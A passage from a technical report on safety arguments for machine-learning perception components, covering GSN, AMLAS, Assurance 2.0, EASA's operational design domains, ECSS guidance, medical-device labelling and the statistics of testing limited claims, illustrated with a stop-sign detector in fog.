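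Good performance within R is of little use if the platform's designers misjudge where R ends. Suppose a designer converts Hawkins's haze limit of 0.5 into visibility using a sign 20 metres away, and so permits driving when visibility is as low as 87 metres. Uniform fog that halves a sign's contrast over 20 metres halves it again over each further 20 metres. A sign 80 metres away would therefore keep one-sixteenth of its contrast, a haze level of 0.94. The detector would perform as reported, but the car would be driving in fog far beyond the tested limit.

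The remaining risk can also be too high when the other three claims are true. In the invented example, a monitor and a perfect fallback reduce the misses to 147 in 100,000 signs, but the budget is one in 20,000, or five in 100,000. Even a monitor that caught every departure from R would leave 97 misses, because the detector misses 0.1% of signs inside R. The platform would need another safeguard, such as a second channel that independently finds at least 97% of the signs the first one misses.

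When the claim is divided into four parts, confidence in the whole can be lower than confidence in each part. If each part has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%, since the 5% chances of error may add up.

### Claims, strategies, context and evidence

Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standardised kind of diagram. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, build theirs from six elements:

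- A goal is a claim that needs support.
- A strategy explains how smaller goals combine to support a larger one.
- A solution is an item of evidence, such as a set of test results.
- Context gives the definitions and conditions under which a goal or strategy applies.
- An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on without proving it.
- A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as the choice of strategy.

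Engineers mark a goal that still lacks support as "undeveloped". They can also reuse a whole argument as a pattern, with curly brackets where the details of a particular system go.

As an illustration, a stop-sign argument could define R as visibility of at least 350 metres, roughly what Hawkins's haze limit implies for a sign 80 metres away.

- Top goal: the risk from missed stop signs is acceptable.
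  - Context: the platform's design, its ODD and the permitted number of misses per 1,000 miles.
  - Assumption: the vehicle safety analysis set the permitted number correctly.
  - Strategy: argue separately about driving inside and outside R.
    - Goal 1: detector version 3.2 has a mean average precision of at least 0.90 when visibility is at least 350 metres.
      - Solution: verification results for each subdomain.
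      - Justification: why 0.90 is enough to satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3.
    - Goal 2: a visibility of 350 metres correctly marks the edge of the tested region.
      - Undeveloped: Hawkins gives no conversion from haze to visibility.
    - Goal 3: the car stays in visibility of at least 350 metres, or the platform responds in time when visibility drops.
      - Solution: operating restrictions and monitor test results.
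    - Goal 4: expected misses, inside and outside R, stay within the permitted number.
      - Solution: a calculation from the operational profile and the measured miss rates.

Goal 1 includes the visibility limit in its wording. An engineer could instead write "the detector meets MLR1" and put the limit in a context document. The logic would be the same, but a reader of the diagram could easily overlook the limit. Someone could also narrow the region later by editing the document, and the goal would then cover less even though its wording hadn't changed.

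GSN helps readers find gaps, but a tidy diagram does not show that the argument is sound. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0* that the notation gives little guidance on judging whether the evidence is good enough, and that engineers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made.

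### AMLAS

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is the University of York's method for building the safety argument alongside the component. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. Paterson and colleagues, who include Hawkins, explain it with the same stop-sign detector that Hawkins uses. Their wording of SR2 removes the ambiguity in his version by requiring the probability of a false stop sign to be below 1% in each frame. Because the two documents share an author and an example, their agreement on method isn't independent confirmation.

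| Stage | What the team does | Where a limit can enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describes the component, its system, its environment and its safety requirements | The description of the environment |
| 2. Requirements | Translates the safety requirements into machine-learning requirements and validates them | The ranges of conditions, such as the fog levels in MLR2 |
| 3. Data | Specifies, creates and validates the datasets | Conditions with too few images |
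| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and selects one using internal test data | Conditions in which the selected model is weaker than its rivals |
| 5. Verification | Tests the selected model on independent data and, where feasible, proves properties mathematically | The conditions in which the model fails a requirement |
| 6. Deployment | Checks the model on its target hardware and plans how to monitor it | The assumptions under which the model is safe to use |

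Each AMLAS stage has a GSN pattern for the team to complete. In the first stage's pattern, the top goal is that the component satisfies its safety requirements "in the defined environment", so the team can include a limit known at the start in the description of the environment. The team finds most limits later, during verification, and AMLAS offers several ways to deal with them.

If the report shows conditions in which the component fails its requirements, the team can repeat earlier stages. It analyses the conditions that caused the errors, decides whether to change the robustness requirements, and gathers more data to improve the model. The team can also argue that the conditions don't matter. For the fog limit, Paterson and colleagues write that if a haze level of 0.5 exceeds what the car will meet in normal operation, the team may argue that the detector satisfies its robustness requirements.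 But MLR2 covers "high" fog, so if high fog lies above 0.5, the team has changed the requirement instead of meeting it. "Normal operation" also leaves out unusual fog, where most of the misses may occur. Paterson and colleagues describe their plot of the limit as illustrative, whereas Hawkins presents the same limit as a result for his selected model, so a safety case would need the underlying measurements.

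The team can also rely on the wider system to handle the errors. In the last stage, the team logs its deployment assumptions, covering the hardware, sensors, software libraries and expected mix of inputs. It also plans how to detect use outside the component's safe scope. If monitoring shows that the component no longer meets its requirements, the system has to recover, for instance by switching to another component or mode.

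Deployment can change the limit. In the worked example, the developers train the detector with one software library but run it in the car with a lighter one, which stores the network's weights at lower precision. The switch may reduce performance, so they repeat the verification on the car's hardware. For a limited claim, they should include conditions near the edge of R in the repeated verification, because a small drop in performance there could push the score below 0.90.

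AMLAS also covers slower changes that cast doubt on the safety requirements themselves. In one application, deploying a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard the designers had not identified. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the affected tissue. This led to a review of the original hazard analysis. A report based only on whether classifications were correct would have shown no failure for such samples.

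Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open question how to define precise metrics, justify the data requirements and keep the evidence valid after release. Chen and colleagues add that the evidence is expensive to produce, and that the process is largely manual and focuses more on development than on systems that keep learning in use.

### Assurance claim points and defeaters

An assurance claim point marks one connection in a GSN diagram and refers readers to a separate argument for trusting that connection. An engineer can place one between a goal and its evidence, between a goal and its context, or between a goal and the smaller goals beneath it. In the stop-sign argument, points in these three positions could refer readers to arguments about whether synthetic haze is good evidence about fog, whether the ODD document is accurate, and whether the four goals are enough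 to support the top goal.

The requirements pattern in AMLAS attaches two of these points to the goal that the model satisfies its requirements, one leading to the argument about training and the other to the argument about data. Moving these arguments out of the main diagram keeps it readable, but readers have to follow the references to learn how strong each step is.

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, makes doubts part of the argument. It calls a recorded reason to doubt a claim a defeater. Engineers have to refute each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. They are meant to search for reasons why the system might be unsafe, and to continue until no credible new information would overturn their judgement. For the stop-sign detector, they might record these defeaters:

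- Real fog hides distant signs more than near ones, but the test haze is even.
- The images come from German roads, and the car will drive in Britain.
- The team chose the boundary of R after seeing the test results.

Tests in measured fog might refute the first of these, and a sample of British images the second.

Assurance 2.0 also restricts each step of an argument to one of five types, which Chen and colleagues list. Each has a counterpart in the stop-sign case:

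- Concretion makes an abstract claim specific, as when "detects stop signs well" becomes a mean average precision of at least 0.90.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another that is equivalent or more useful, as when a haze level becomes a visibility.
- Decomposition divides a claim into smaller ones, such as the four claims about R.
- Calculation derives a claim from numbers, such as the expected number of misses.
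- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to test results or analysis.

A step may need a side claim to justify it. For example, to replace haze with visibility, engineers would need the side claim that if a detector copes with synthetic haze, it also copes with real fog of the corresponding density. This claim is the weakest part of Hawkins's fog result, and stating it explicitly allows someone to test it.

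Engineers who want their system to pass may not search hard for defeaters, which can leave the list incomplete. Chen and colleagues identify this confirmation bias as a remaining weakness of Assurance 2.0, along with the lack of a standard way to break claims down. They propose a template for checking six factors, taken from quality control in manufacturing, in each of requirements, verification and use after release. The factors are people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The template may help engineers consider doubts they would have missed, but it can't prove that they have considered them all, particularly for features that nobody has listed.

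### Boundaries drawn after testing

A team that draws R after seeing its test results can easily choose a boundary that has nothing to do with the detector's failures. Suppose the detector misses 5% of signs in all conditions, and so misses 6 of 120 images. The team looks for a feature that explains the misses, such as whether the road is wet or the sign leans. It checks 50 features, each of which divides the images in half but has no effect on the detector.

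The chance that all six misses fall in the same half for a given feature is 2.7%. If the features are independent, the chance that this happens for at least one of the 50 is 75%. The team would then have 60 images without a miss, one more than the 59 needed for SR1. It could report that SR1 holds on dry roads, although the detector is no better there than on wet ones.

Fresh images from inside the region would usually expose the mistake, because the detector would pass 59 new tests only 4.8% of the time. If the detector fails, the team can redraw the boundary, but it then needs another set of new images. Over three attempts, the chance of at least one lucky pass rises to 14%. The safety case should therefore record every attempt, including the failures.

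A team that can't get fresh data could list the possible boundaries before testing. If it lists four possible fog limits, the Bonferroni correction means it needs 86 tests without a failure, instead of 59, for each limit it wants to claim. A physical explanation for a boundary also makes it less likely that the boundary is a coincidence. Fog reduces contrast, which is a good reason to expect some limit in fog, but this doesn't establish where the limit is.

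AMLAS and Hawkins both require independent verification data. Once engineers have used those data to redraw R or revise MLR2, they can no longer use them to confirm a boundary.

### Linking component targets to vehicle risk

Even a well-tested boundary depends on a threshold that someone chose, which is why *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* objects to ISO/PAS 8800 taking component targets for granted. In AMLAS, this dependence appears in the first pattern as an assumption that the system safety process has identified the component's requirements. The diagram gives no evidence for that assumption, so if system safety was translated into the wrong component requirements, the car can be unsafe even when everything else in the diagram is correct.

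The objection applies mainly to cars that drive themselves. When a driver supervises, engineers can set a target for the whole vehicle, such as one lane-keeping failure in 1,000 hours, and check it in road tests. From level 3 upwards, acceptable failure rates are so low that checking them by road tests alone would take a large fleet many years. Engineers therefore have to work from component performance, and *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes ISO 21448 as vague about how to do so.

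In response, the paper estimates each component's failure probability and calculates the effect on the vehicle. In its example, a car has three sensors and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians, respectively. Adjusted for the small counts, their estimated failure probabilities are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors fail together is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, a hundred times as many.

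Most of that saving comes from assuming that the sensors fail independently, as the paper does for a first analysis. If fog made two sensors fail together in one encounter in 10,000, the true rate would be about ten times the calculated one.

Nolte and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no method for linking vehicle and component requirements. One possible defence is that ISO, as Hawkins restates it, requires developers to show that their refined AI safety requirements are reasonable for achieving the requirements allocated to the system. However, this requirement does not include a method for showing it.

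Nolte and colleagues propose starting from the vehicle's behaviour. In their hypothetical case, a car passes a row of parked vehicles as a pedestrian is about to step out between two of them. Engineers first establish that following the lane too fast is hazardous here, whatever causes it. They then find that the specification omits hidden areas where a pedestrian might be, so they require the training data to contain labelled examples of such areas. The example connects a road hazard to a dataset requirement but doesn't produce a figure for how well the model must perform. For the stop-sign detector, the same reasoning could explain why the dataset needs fog, but not why MLR1 should be 0.90 rather than 0.95. Nolte and colleagues call the approach a starting point that needs further research.

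Nolte and colleagues also argue that much of the difficulty in applying established engineering methods comes from the open environment, which rule-based vehicles face too, and not from machine learning alone. They are answering Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, who has said that machine learning "breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development process in which each level of specification has a matching level of testing. If they are right, engineers can often use methods from other automated vehicles to argue that the car stays within R and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers still need evidence specific to AI to support the claim about performance within R.

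### Questions to ask of a limited claim

A reader who finds a claim such as "the detector meets MLR1 in visibility of at least 350 metres" can ask:

- Which version of the detector did the team test, and on which hardware and camera?
- Does the limit appear in the claim itself, and who has to approve a change to it?
- Did the team fix the boundary before the tests? If not, what new data confirmed it, and how many earlier boundaries failed?
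- How does the car measure the limit, and how much warning does it need before leaving the region?
- What controls the car outside the region, and what evidence is there for that fallback?
- How did the engineers derive the threshold from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle?
- Which doubts remain open, and who accepted them?
- Which changes after release would make the evidence invalid?

The final question matters because the argument has to remain true while the car is in use. The contents list of ISO's specification includes subclauses on evaluating the assurance argument and on re-evaluating it periodically during operation. Nolte and colleagues argue that in severe cases a manufacturer should be able to ground its fleet until it has fixed the problem.

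### Limits in published cases

Published accounts of safety arguments differ in which limits they disclose. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* says that BMW's level 3 system operates only in motorway traffic jams and at up to 60 kilometres an hour. A car can easily check its speed, and a driver can understand both conditions. But these limits apply to the whole driving function, not to a particular AI component. The paper also warns that its examples sacrifice some realism, especially in their numbers, so readers shouldn't treat its three-sensor calculation as evidence about BMW's car.

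Paterson and colleagues cite several applications of AMLAS. One is a complete argument for a wildfire alert system, organised around the hazards of missing a real fire and reporting a false one. Another is an independent safety case for automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. A third covers the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. The hardest part of that case was defining the scope and safety requirements, and clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on which treatments would be unsafe. The summary of these cases describes hazards and lessons but gives no boundaries in the input space.

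The battery study by Skoglund and colleagues states the cell type and temperature that its network's data came from. They considered ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 sufficient for this system because it has no complex sensors. A camera-based detector would also need ISO 21448, so its safety case would have to cover more kinds of limit.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) presents an argument about large language models in vehicles that it acknowledges is incomplete. The argument uses GSN to connect a top-level claim to two controls against delayed steering. The paper finds that the existing solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 do not yet fully address the problems these models raise. The necessary evidence is split between the model's supplier and the engineers who put the model in a car. The paper concludes that safety specialists will have to work with model providers in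 a fundamentally different way.

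## Similar duties in aviation, space, medical devices and general standards

Aircraft, satellites and hospital scanners can all use trained models that work in some conditions and fail in others. The documents that apply to them differ in how they describe the input space, what developers must show across it, what developers must disclose when the evidence covers only part of it, and who receives that disclosure. They also differ in legal force, since medical labelling rules are law, while the aviation and space documents on machine learning are guidance or drafts.

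### EASA's two domains

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work with one as a team (Level 2), if the model stops learning before approval. EASA does not treat the paper as definitive guidance, but may refer to it in individual certification projects.

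EASA describes the input space at two levels. The operational domain (OD) contains the conditions under which the whole system should work. The operational design domain (ODD) applies to the AI component and adds detail, such as the brightness and contrast of a camera image or the blur that vibration causes. In the car industry, "ODD" usually refers to the whole driving system, so engineers who work in both fields need to check how each document uses the term.

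The ranges in the ODD can be narrower than those in the OD. EASA explains that this limits the design to the area where the model performs as required, for example by setting stricter weather limits. This nearly makes the fulfilled region part of the component's definition. The supplier of the stop-sign detector could limit the ODD to "no more than medium fog", and the detector would then meet MLR1 throughout its ODD even if the car's OD included high fog.

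Objective DA-08 helps prevent a supplier from making this change without telling anyone. It calls for developers to document that they have passed all derived requirements to the engineers responsible for the system, including those who assess its safety. Derived requirements arise during development and may not trace to a higher-level requirement. A fog limit added only because of the detector's test results is an example. Objective DA-09 calls for evidence that developers have validated these requirements and determined their effect on the safety assessment.

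Much the same people therefore learn about the limit as under ISO/PAS 8800, but they receive it as a requirement instead of a list of failures. A requirement is easier to enforce but can contain less information. For example, the system's engineers cannot tell from "visibility of at least 350 metres" whether the detector fails below that figure or whether nobody tested it there.

EASA also allows developers to stop refining the ODD once the model reaches certain performance targets. This creates a risk that they will draw the boundary to suit the test results. Experts have to review the ranges and how they depend on each other, but confirming the boundary still requires new test data. EASA expects independent training and test sets, but suggests that low-criticality applications could share some data between them. Even a small overlap can inflate the test scores, as the leakage experiment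 on automotive images showed.

Developers also have to work out how the two domains relate. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's framework gives only limited guidance on turning system-level assumptions into an ODD and keeping each traceable to the other. Nolte and colleagues make a similar criticism of ISO/PAS 8800.

### Covering the whole domain with test data

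Once developers have defined the ODD, they have to test all of it. For objective DM-08, EASA anticipates "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026) that EASA leaves open how to demonstrate this coverage.

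One approach EASA suggests is to divide the parameters into hypercubes, multidimensional boxes much like the cells in Hawkins's table, and check how much data each contains. In an earlier report, EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace tried a similar check that combined mission patterns with operating environments. Stefani and colleagues note that EASA and Collins judged the resulting distribution by eye and did not specify how small the subdivisions should be.

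Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose a more exact procedure:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this hides no difference that matters for safety.
2. Find out which parameters depend on each other, and separate physical laws from statistical tendencies.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or irrelevant to safety.
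4. Divide each parameter into ranges, with sizes that depend on how critical the parameter is.
5. Check that each remaining combination contains at least one test, and list those that do not.

They applied the procedure to VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system under development that advises pilots on vertical manoeuvres. They divided the relative altitude of the two aircraft into 100 ranges, each aircraft's vertical rate into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. These four parameters alone give 6,144,000 combinations.

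Physical limits rule out danger in many parts of the input space. At the highest vertical rates in the study, 3,200 feet a minute for each aircraft, two aircraft approach each other vertically at about 107 feet a second. With five seconds left, they can close a vertical gap of at most 533 feet, so a pair 1,000 feet apart vertically cannot collide in that encounter. Using such constraints, Stefani and colleagues reduced the space to be verified by roughly 60%.

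Under their procedure, developers turn each untested combination into a new test scenario and repeat the check until no gaps remain. Developers can remove a combination if they prove that it is impossible or harmless, but they need the certification authority's agreement to remove one because it is rare. Without that agreement, high fog would stay in the stop-sign car's test space even if it occurred in only 0.5% of encounters.

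The procedure has the same weakness as combinatorial coverage, because it counts a combination as covered after one test, whatever the result. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that coverage is necessary for correct behaviour but does not guarantee it.

### What EASA's research partners found

EASA commissioned a two-year project by researchers from Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis on how to meet some of the agency's objectives. The final report, the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. No method the researchers tested could isolate even a few of these factors. The results always needed expert interpretation, and no single tool was enough for any particular problem. These are the consortium's conclusions, not EASA's official position.

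The project used three aviation tasks:

- **Transcribing air traffic control instructions.** The target was a word error rate of 10%, regardless of noise, accent and rate of speech.
- **Finding damage on aircraft**, such as dents and lightning strikes. The target was 95% accuracy.
- **Avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.** The goal was a network that completely reproduces a set of lookup tables.

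The word error rate could average 10% and still be much higher for one accent, so the first target has to apply to each condition separately. The lookup tables are easier to cover because they have a finite number of inputs, each with a known answer, so developers can check them all. Speech was the hardest to assess, and the methods the MLEAP Consortium tried on numerical representations of it gave no helpful results.

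The consortium recommends using the ODD to specify what data to collect, then using the trained model's behaviour to find what is still missing. Its results also mean that a claim of complete test data is partly an expert judgement. Readers of such a claim need to know which methods the experts used and how they interpreted the results.

EASA also worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped development process, which adds steps for data and training to the usual V-shaped one. After training, developers test the model, estimate how well it will perform on new inputs and study its failures. They can then pass the failure cases to the engineers who assess the system's safety.

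Cima and colleagues stress that performance guarantees require operational inputs to come from the distribution identified during development. This condition is stricter than an ODD limit, because an ODD defines which inputs may occur, while a distribution also defines how often. Such a guarantee therefore needs to come with an operational profile, and it can lapse even while the system stays within its ODD.

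### Aviation rules still in draft

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. It also covers Level 3 systems, which may operate without a person present. There may be no one to notice that such a system has left its ODD, so the limit has to be enforceable without a user.

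Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step in a longer rulemaking task.

In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants, including "What should the system not be used for?" and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. EASA also considers that users, organisations and authorities all need information about a system's limitations. This audience is wider than the system engineers who receive derived requirements, and each group needs a different level of detail.

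Industry is writing its own standard, which SAE International will publish as ARP6983 and EUROCAE as ED-324. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides on the seventh draft, the first issue will cover only supervised learning with models that stay fixed in use. It will apply up to development assurance level C, for failures with major effects, but not to the two higher levels, for failures with hazardous or catastrophic effects.

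The first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE then opened its own review, which it announced in *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The slides gave June 2026 as the publication target, while EUROCAE had listed 31 December 2026, so developers should check the standard's status before planning to use it.

The slides describe the outcome but don't specify what developers must show over the input space. A deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and a qualified model may still have open problem reports, which are records of known problems that remain at approval. A detector's weakness in fog could perhaps be recorded in such a report. If developers instead wrote the fog limit into the requirement, the detector would be "correct" and there would be no problem to report. As with MLR1 and MLR2, how the limitation appears would depend on the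 wording of the requirement.

### Space and the bounding region

ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) gives guidance for European space projects. ECSS is a joint effort of the European Space Agency, national agencies and industry associations to develop common standards. The handbook does not cover the most critical category of software, on which lives depend. Because the space agencies have not yet finalised standards for AI, each project sets its own.

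The ECSS handbook describes the input space using operational scenarios and an ODD. It recommends testing "slices" of that space separately, such as the darkest images a camera is likely to take or the inputs that signal the greatest danger. If a model performs badly on a slice, the handbook suggests collecting similar data and retraining the model. This part of the handbook treats a weak slice mainly as something to repair. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a duty to report any weakness that remains.

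ISO/PAS 8800 refers developers to equivalence classes, but ECSS considers testing by equivalence class impractical for most machine learning because the models and their inputs are too complex. ECSS recommends statistical testing instead, including methods that steer samples towards likely failures.

ECSS advises developers to consider how ageing affects sensor noise when they plan tests for space systems. A fulfilled region measured with a new camera may shrink during a mission, and usually nobody can replace the camera. A report for a spacecraft would therefore need to include the noise level at which the evidence holds, and ideally the worst level expected by the end of the mission.

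As a rule of thumb, ECSS treats an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) above 0.9 as very good and recommends discarding models that score below 0.8, though it notes that the acceptable level depends on the application. This rule cannot replace a threshold derived from a hazard. A stop-sign detector with a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83 has an F1 score of 0.90, but it misses 17% of signs, more than three times the share that SR1 allows.

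The handbook's "bounding region" is a different kind of limit, because it lies in the space of outputs. Let χ be the set of allowed inputs and *f* the model. Engineers calculate a region B that contains every output the model can produce for those inputs:

*f*(χ) ⊆ B.

They try to make B as small as possible. If B lies entirely inside the system's safe zone, no input in χ can produce an unsafe output.

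The calculation often overestimates the range of outputs, so a failure to prove safety does not show that the model is unsafe. For example, suppose *y* = *x* − max(0, *x*), with *x* between 0 and 1. The two terms are equal over this range, so *y* is always 0. Bounding each term separately gives a range of 0 to 1 for both, and therefore −1 to 1 for *y*. If the safe zone runs from −0.5 to 0.5, this method cannot prove safety even though every output is safe.

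Even a successful proof applies only to inputs in χ, and it shows that outputs are safe, not that they are correct. Engineers may be able to define a range of thruster commands that is safe in every permitted situation, but they cannot define a safe output for a stop-sign detector without knowing what is in the picture. An output of "no sign" is harmless on an empty road but dangerous at a junction. A bounding region is therefore most useful where engineers can recognise a dangerous output without knowing the correct one.

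ECSS warns that such proofs are difficult even for shallow neural networks and may take more computing power than training. It recommends weighing them against a safety cage, which is additional hardware or software that monitors and limits what the model can do.

### Medical devices and the clinician

In medicine, clinicians are often the people who must act on a device's limits. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a device's instructions to state its intended purpose, the patients it is for and its contra-indications (circumstances in which nobody should use it). US law requires similar information for prescription devices. These duties apply whether or not a device uses AI.

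In *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the British medicines regulator set out ten principles. Under one of these, manufacturers should give users clear information about the intended use, acceptable inputs, known limitations, the training and test data, and the model's performance for appropriate subgroups. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA also recommends evaluating performance by subgroup.

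Suppose a manufacturer has tested its program for finding pneumonia in chest X-rays only on adults. The manufacturer can restrict the intended use to adults, and clinicians can easily apply the limit because they know the patient's age. But the label does not physically prevent a hospital from using the program on a child, and American doctors may lawfully use a device in ways its label does not cover. A driving platform, by contrast, can enforce a fog limit automatically if it has a suitable sensor.

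Each subgroup also needs to include enough patients with the disease. To show with 95% confidence that the program misses at most 5% of pneumonias in a subgroup, the manufacturer must test it on 59 pneumonia cases from that subgroup without a miss. If one in ten patients in the subgroup has pneumonia, that requires X-rays from about 590 patients. For small subgroups, the manufacturer may only be able to state on the label that the evidence is insufficient.

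### General functional safety

Many industries base their functional-safety work on IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 discusses how AI fits into this approach. It is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes, according to whether existing safety standards are sufficient, additional methods can fill the gaps, or no known methods can. The class does not show that a particular detector works in clear air but fails in fog, so developers would still need to describe separately the inputs for which it meets its safety requirements.

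ISO/IEC is preparing TS 22440, a series of technical specifications on the same subject. The vote on the committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. At that stage the text could still change before publication.

### Who learns of the limit, and whether untested means excluded

| Document | Description of the input space | What developers have to show | What happens if the evidence covers only part | Who learns of the limit | Status |
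|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800, as Hawkins restates it | Semantic and syntactic definitions | Test cases that adequately verify the requirements | Developers list insufficiencies and their subdomains | Designers of the encompassing system | Published specification, under revision |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | OD for the system, ODD for the component | Test data that cover the whole ODD | Developers add data or narrow the ODD | System and safety engineers | Non-binding guidance |
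| ARP6983 / ED-324, 2025 slides | Not specified | Performance at set thresholds | Approval may include open problem reports | Not specified | Draft |
| ECSS handbook | Operational scenarios and ODD | Performance overall and on selected slices, with proofs where feasible | Developers retrain the model or add a safety cage | Depends on the project | Guidance |
| Medical devices | Intended use, patient groups and acceptable inputs | Performance in the intended patients and relevant subgroups | The manufacturer restricts the use or states the limitation | Clinicians, other users and regulators | Labelling law, with guidance on AI |

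These approaches treat the same test results differently. In the earlier example with 700 passing, 300 failing and 728 undecided cells, the list of insufficiencies that Hawkins describes would include only the 300 failing cells. Under EASA's approach, the supplier would have to cover the undecided cells with test data or remove them from the ODD. If each undecided cell contained one image, the criterion of Stefani and colleagues would count all 728 as covered. A report therefore needs separate entries for "covered" and "fulfilled".

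An untested region is excluded only if something keeps the system out of it. If snow is removed from a detector's ODD, the platform has to recognise snow and respond, or a person has to decide not to drive. Similarly, a medical label relies on the clinician to enforce its exclusions. For each excluded region, the report should identify who or what enforces the exclusion. If nothing does, the platform's designers should treat the region as part of normal use and count its possible failures in the remaining risk.

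How to express the limit also depends on who receives it. A platform designer needs miss rates, test numbers and software versions, while a clinician needs a short statement about a patient or an image. Hawkins's restatement of the reporting duty does not mention drivers, but the person who has to take over in a level 3 car needs to know before setting out that thick fog may end automated driving.

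## Why very high-dimensional inputs limit what can be reported

The dimension of an input is the number of separate values it contains. The VerticalCAS study used four input parameters, and the battery estimator receives 900 numbers for each estimate. With four parameters, engineers can state a valid range for each and test every combination of ranges. A camera image has hundreds of thousands of values, none of which means anything on its own. Any report about an image-based detector is therefore based on a tiny part of its possible inputs, which limits the claims a supplier can support.

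### How many images there are

A 640 × 480 colour image has 307,200 pixels with three values each, or 921,600 values in total. If each value can take 256 levels, there are 256 to the power 921,600 possible images, or about 10 to the power 2,219,000. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on formal methods for neural networks, gives the number of possible images as at most 256 to the power 3*n* for an image of *n* pixels.

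A test covers one of these images, and even a proof of local robustness, which covers a neighbourhood around one image, covers very little of the space. If a tool proved that the detector gives the right answer whenever each value changes by no more than two grey levels, each value would have five permitted settings. The neighbourhood would then contain up to 5 to the power 921,600 images, or about 10 to the power 644,000, which is only 1 part in 10 to the power 1,575,263 of the whole space. Proofs around a billion test images would raise this to 1 part in 10 to the power 1,575,254.

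Larger neighbourhoods barely help. Even if a proof allowed each input value to take 255 of its 256 levels, it would cover less than 1 part in 10 to the power 1,566 of the input space.

These shares show that nobody can support a claim about all images by checking most of them. They aren't evidence that the detector is unsafe, because nearly all of the uncovered images look like noise. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) makes a similar point about training and test data, which specify what a learned component should do but always incompletely, because no team can collect every combination of camera image and lidar measurement. Safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two known examples should produce a response between the two known responses. This assumption can fail even when only one quantity varies, as it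 did for the CIFAR-10 image that a network labelled wrongly in thin haze, correctly in slightly thicker haze and wrongly again in still thicker haze.

### Features postpone the problem

Developers avoid counting pixels by describing scenes. ISO/IEC requires a set of clearly defined attributes for each domain and gives the example of a face detector. Its attributes include a minimum face size of 40 × 40 pixels, more than 70% of the face visible, and a limited range of camera angles. Three attributes are easy to handle, but the number of cells multiplies with every feature. If each feature has four levels, the numbers grow as follows:

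| Features | Cells | Pairs of values | Combinations of three values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4,096 | 240 | 1,280 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 720 | 7,680 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 3,040 | 72,960 |

Hawkins's six features, three with three levels and three with four, give 1,728 cells. Twenty features would be reasonable for a road scene, since his list leaves out snow, the road surface, the background, the sign's height and tilt, and dirt on the lens. With four levels per feature and 59 tests per cell, twenty features would require about 65 trillion tests. A thousand cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day would need almost nine million years to encounter that many signs, even if the encounters were spread evenly over the cells.

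*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024), a study of safety arguments for a driverless regional train, reports that researchers have not settled how detailed a description of the operating domain must be, and therefore how many features are enough. A cautious level of detail leads to an impractically high number of test samples.

Pairwise testing can cover all 3,040 pairs of values with a few dozen well-chosen images, since each image contains 190 pairs. But 40 images contain at most 45,600 of the 72,960 combinations of three values, so at least 27,360 would never be tested. A detector that fails only when the road is wet, the sun is low and the sign leans could pass every test.

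Running many tests for each pair reduces this risk without removing it, because a pair's average can still hide a bad combination.

### The feature that nobody listed

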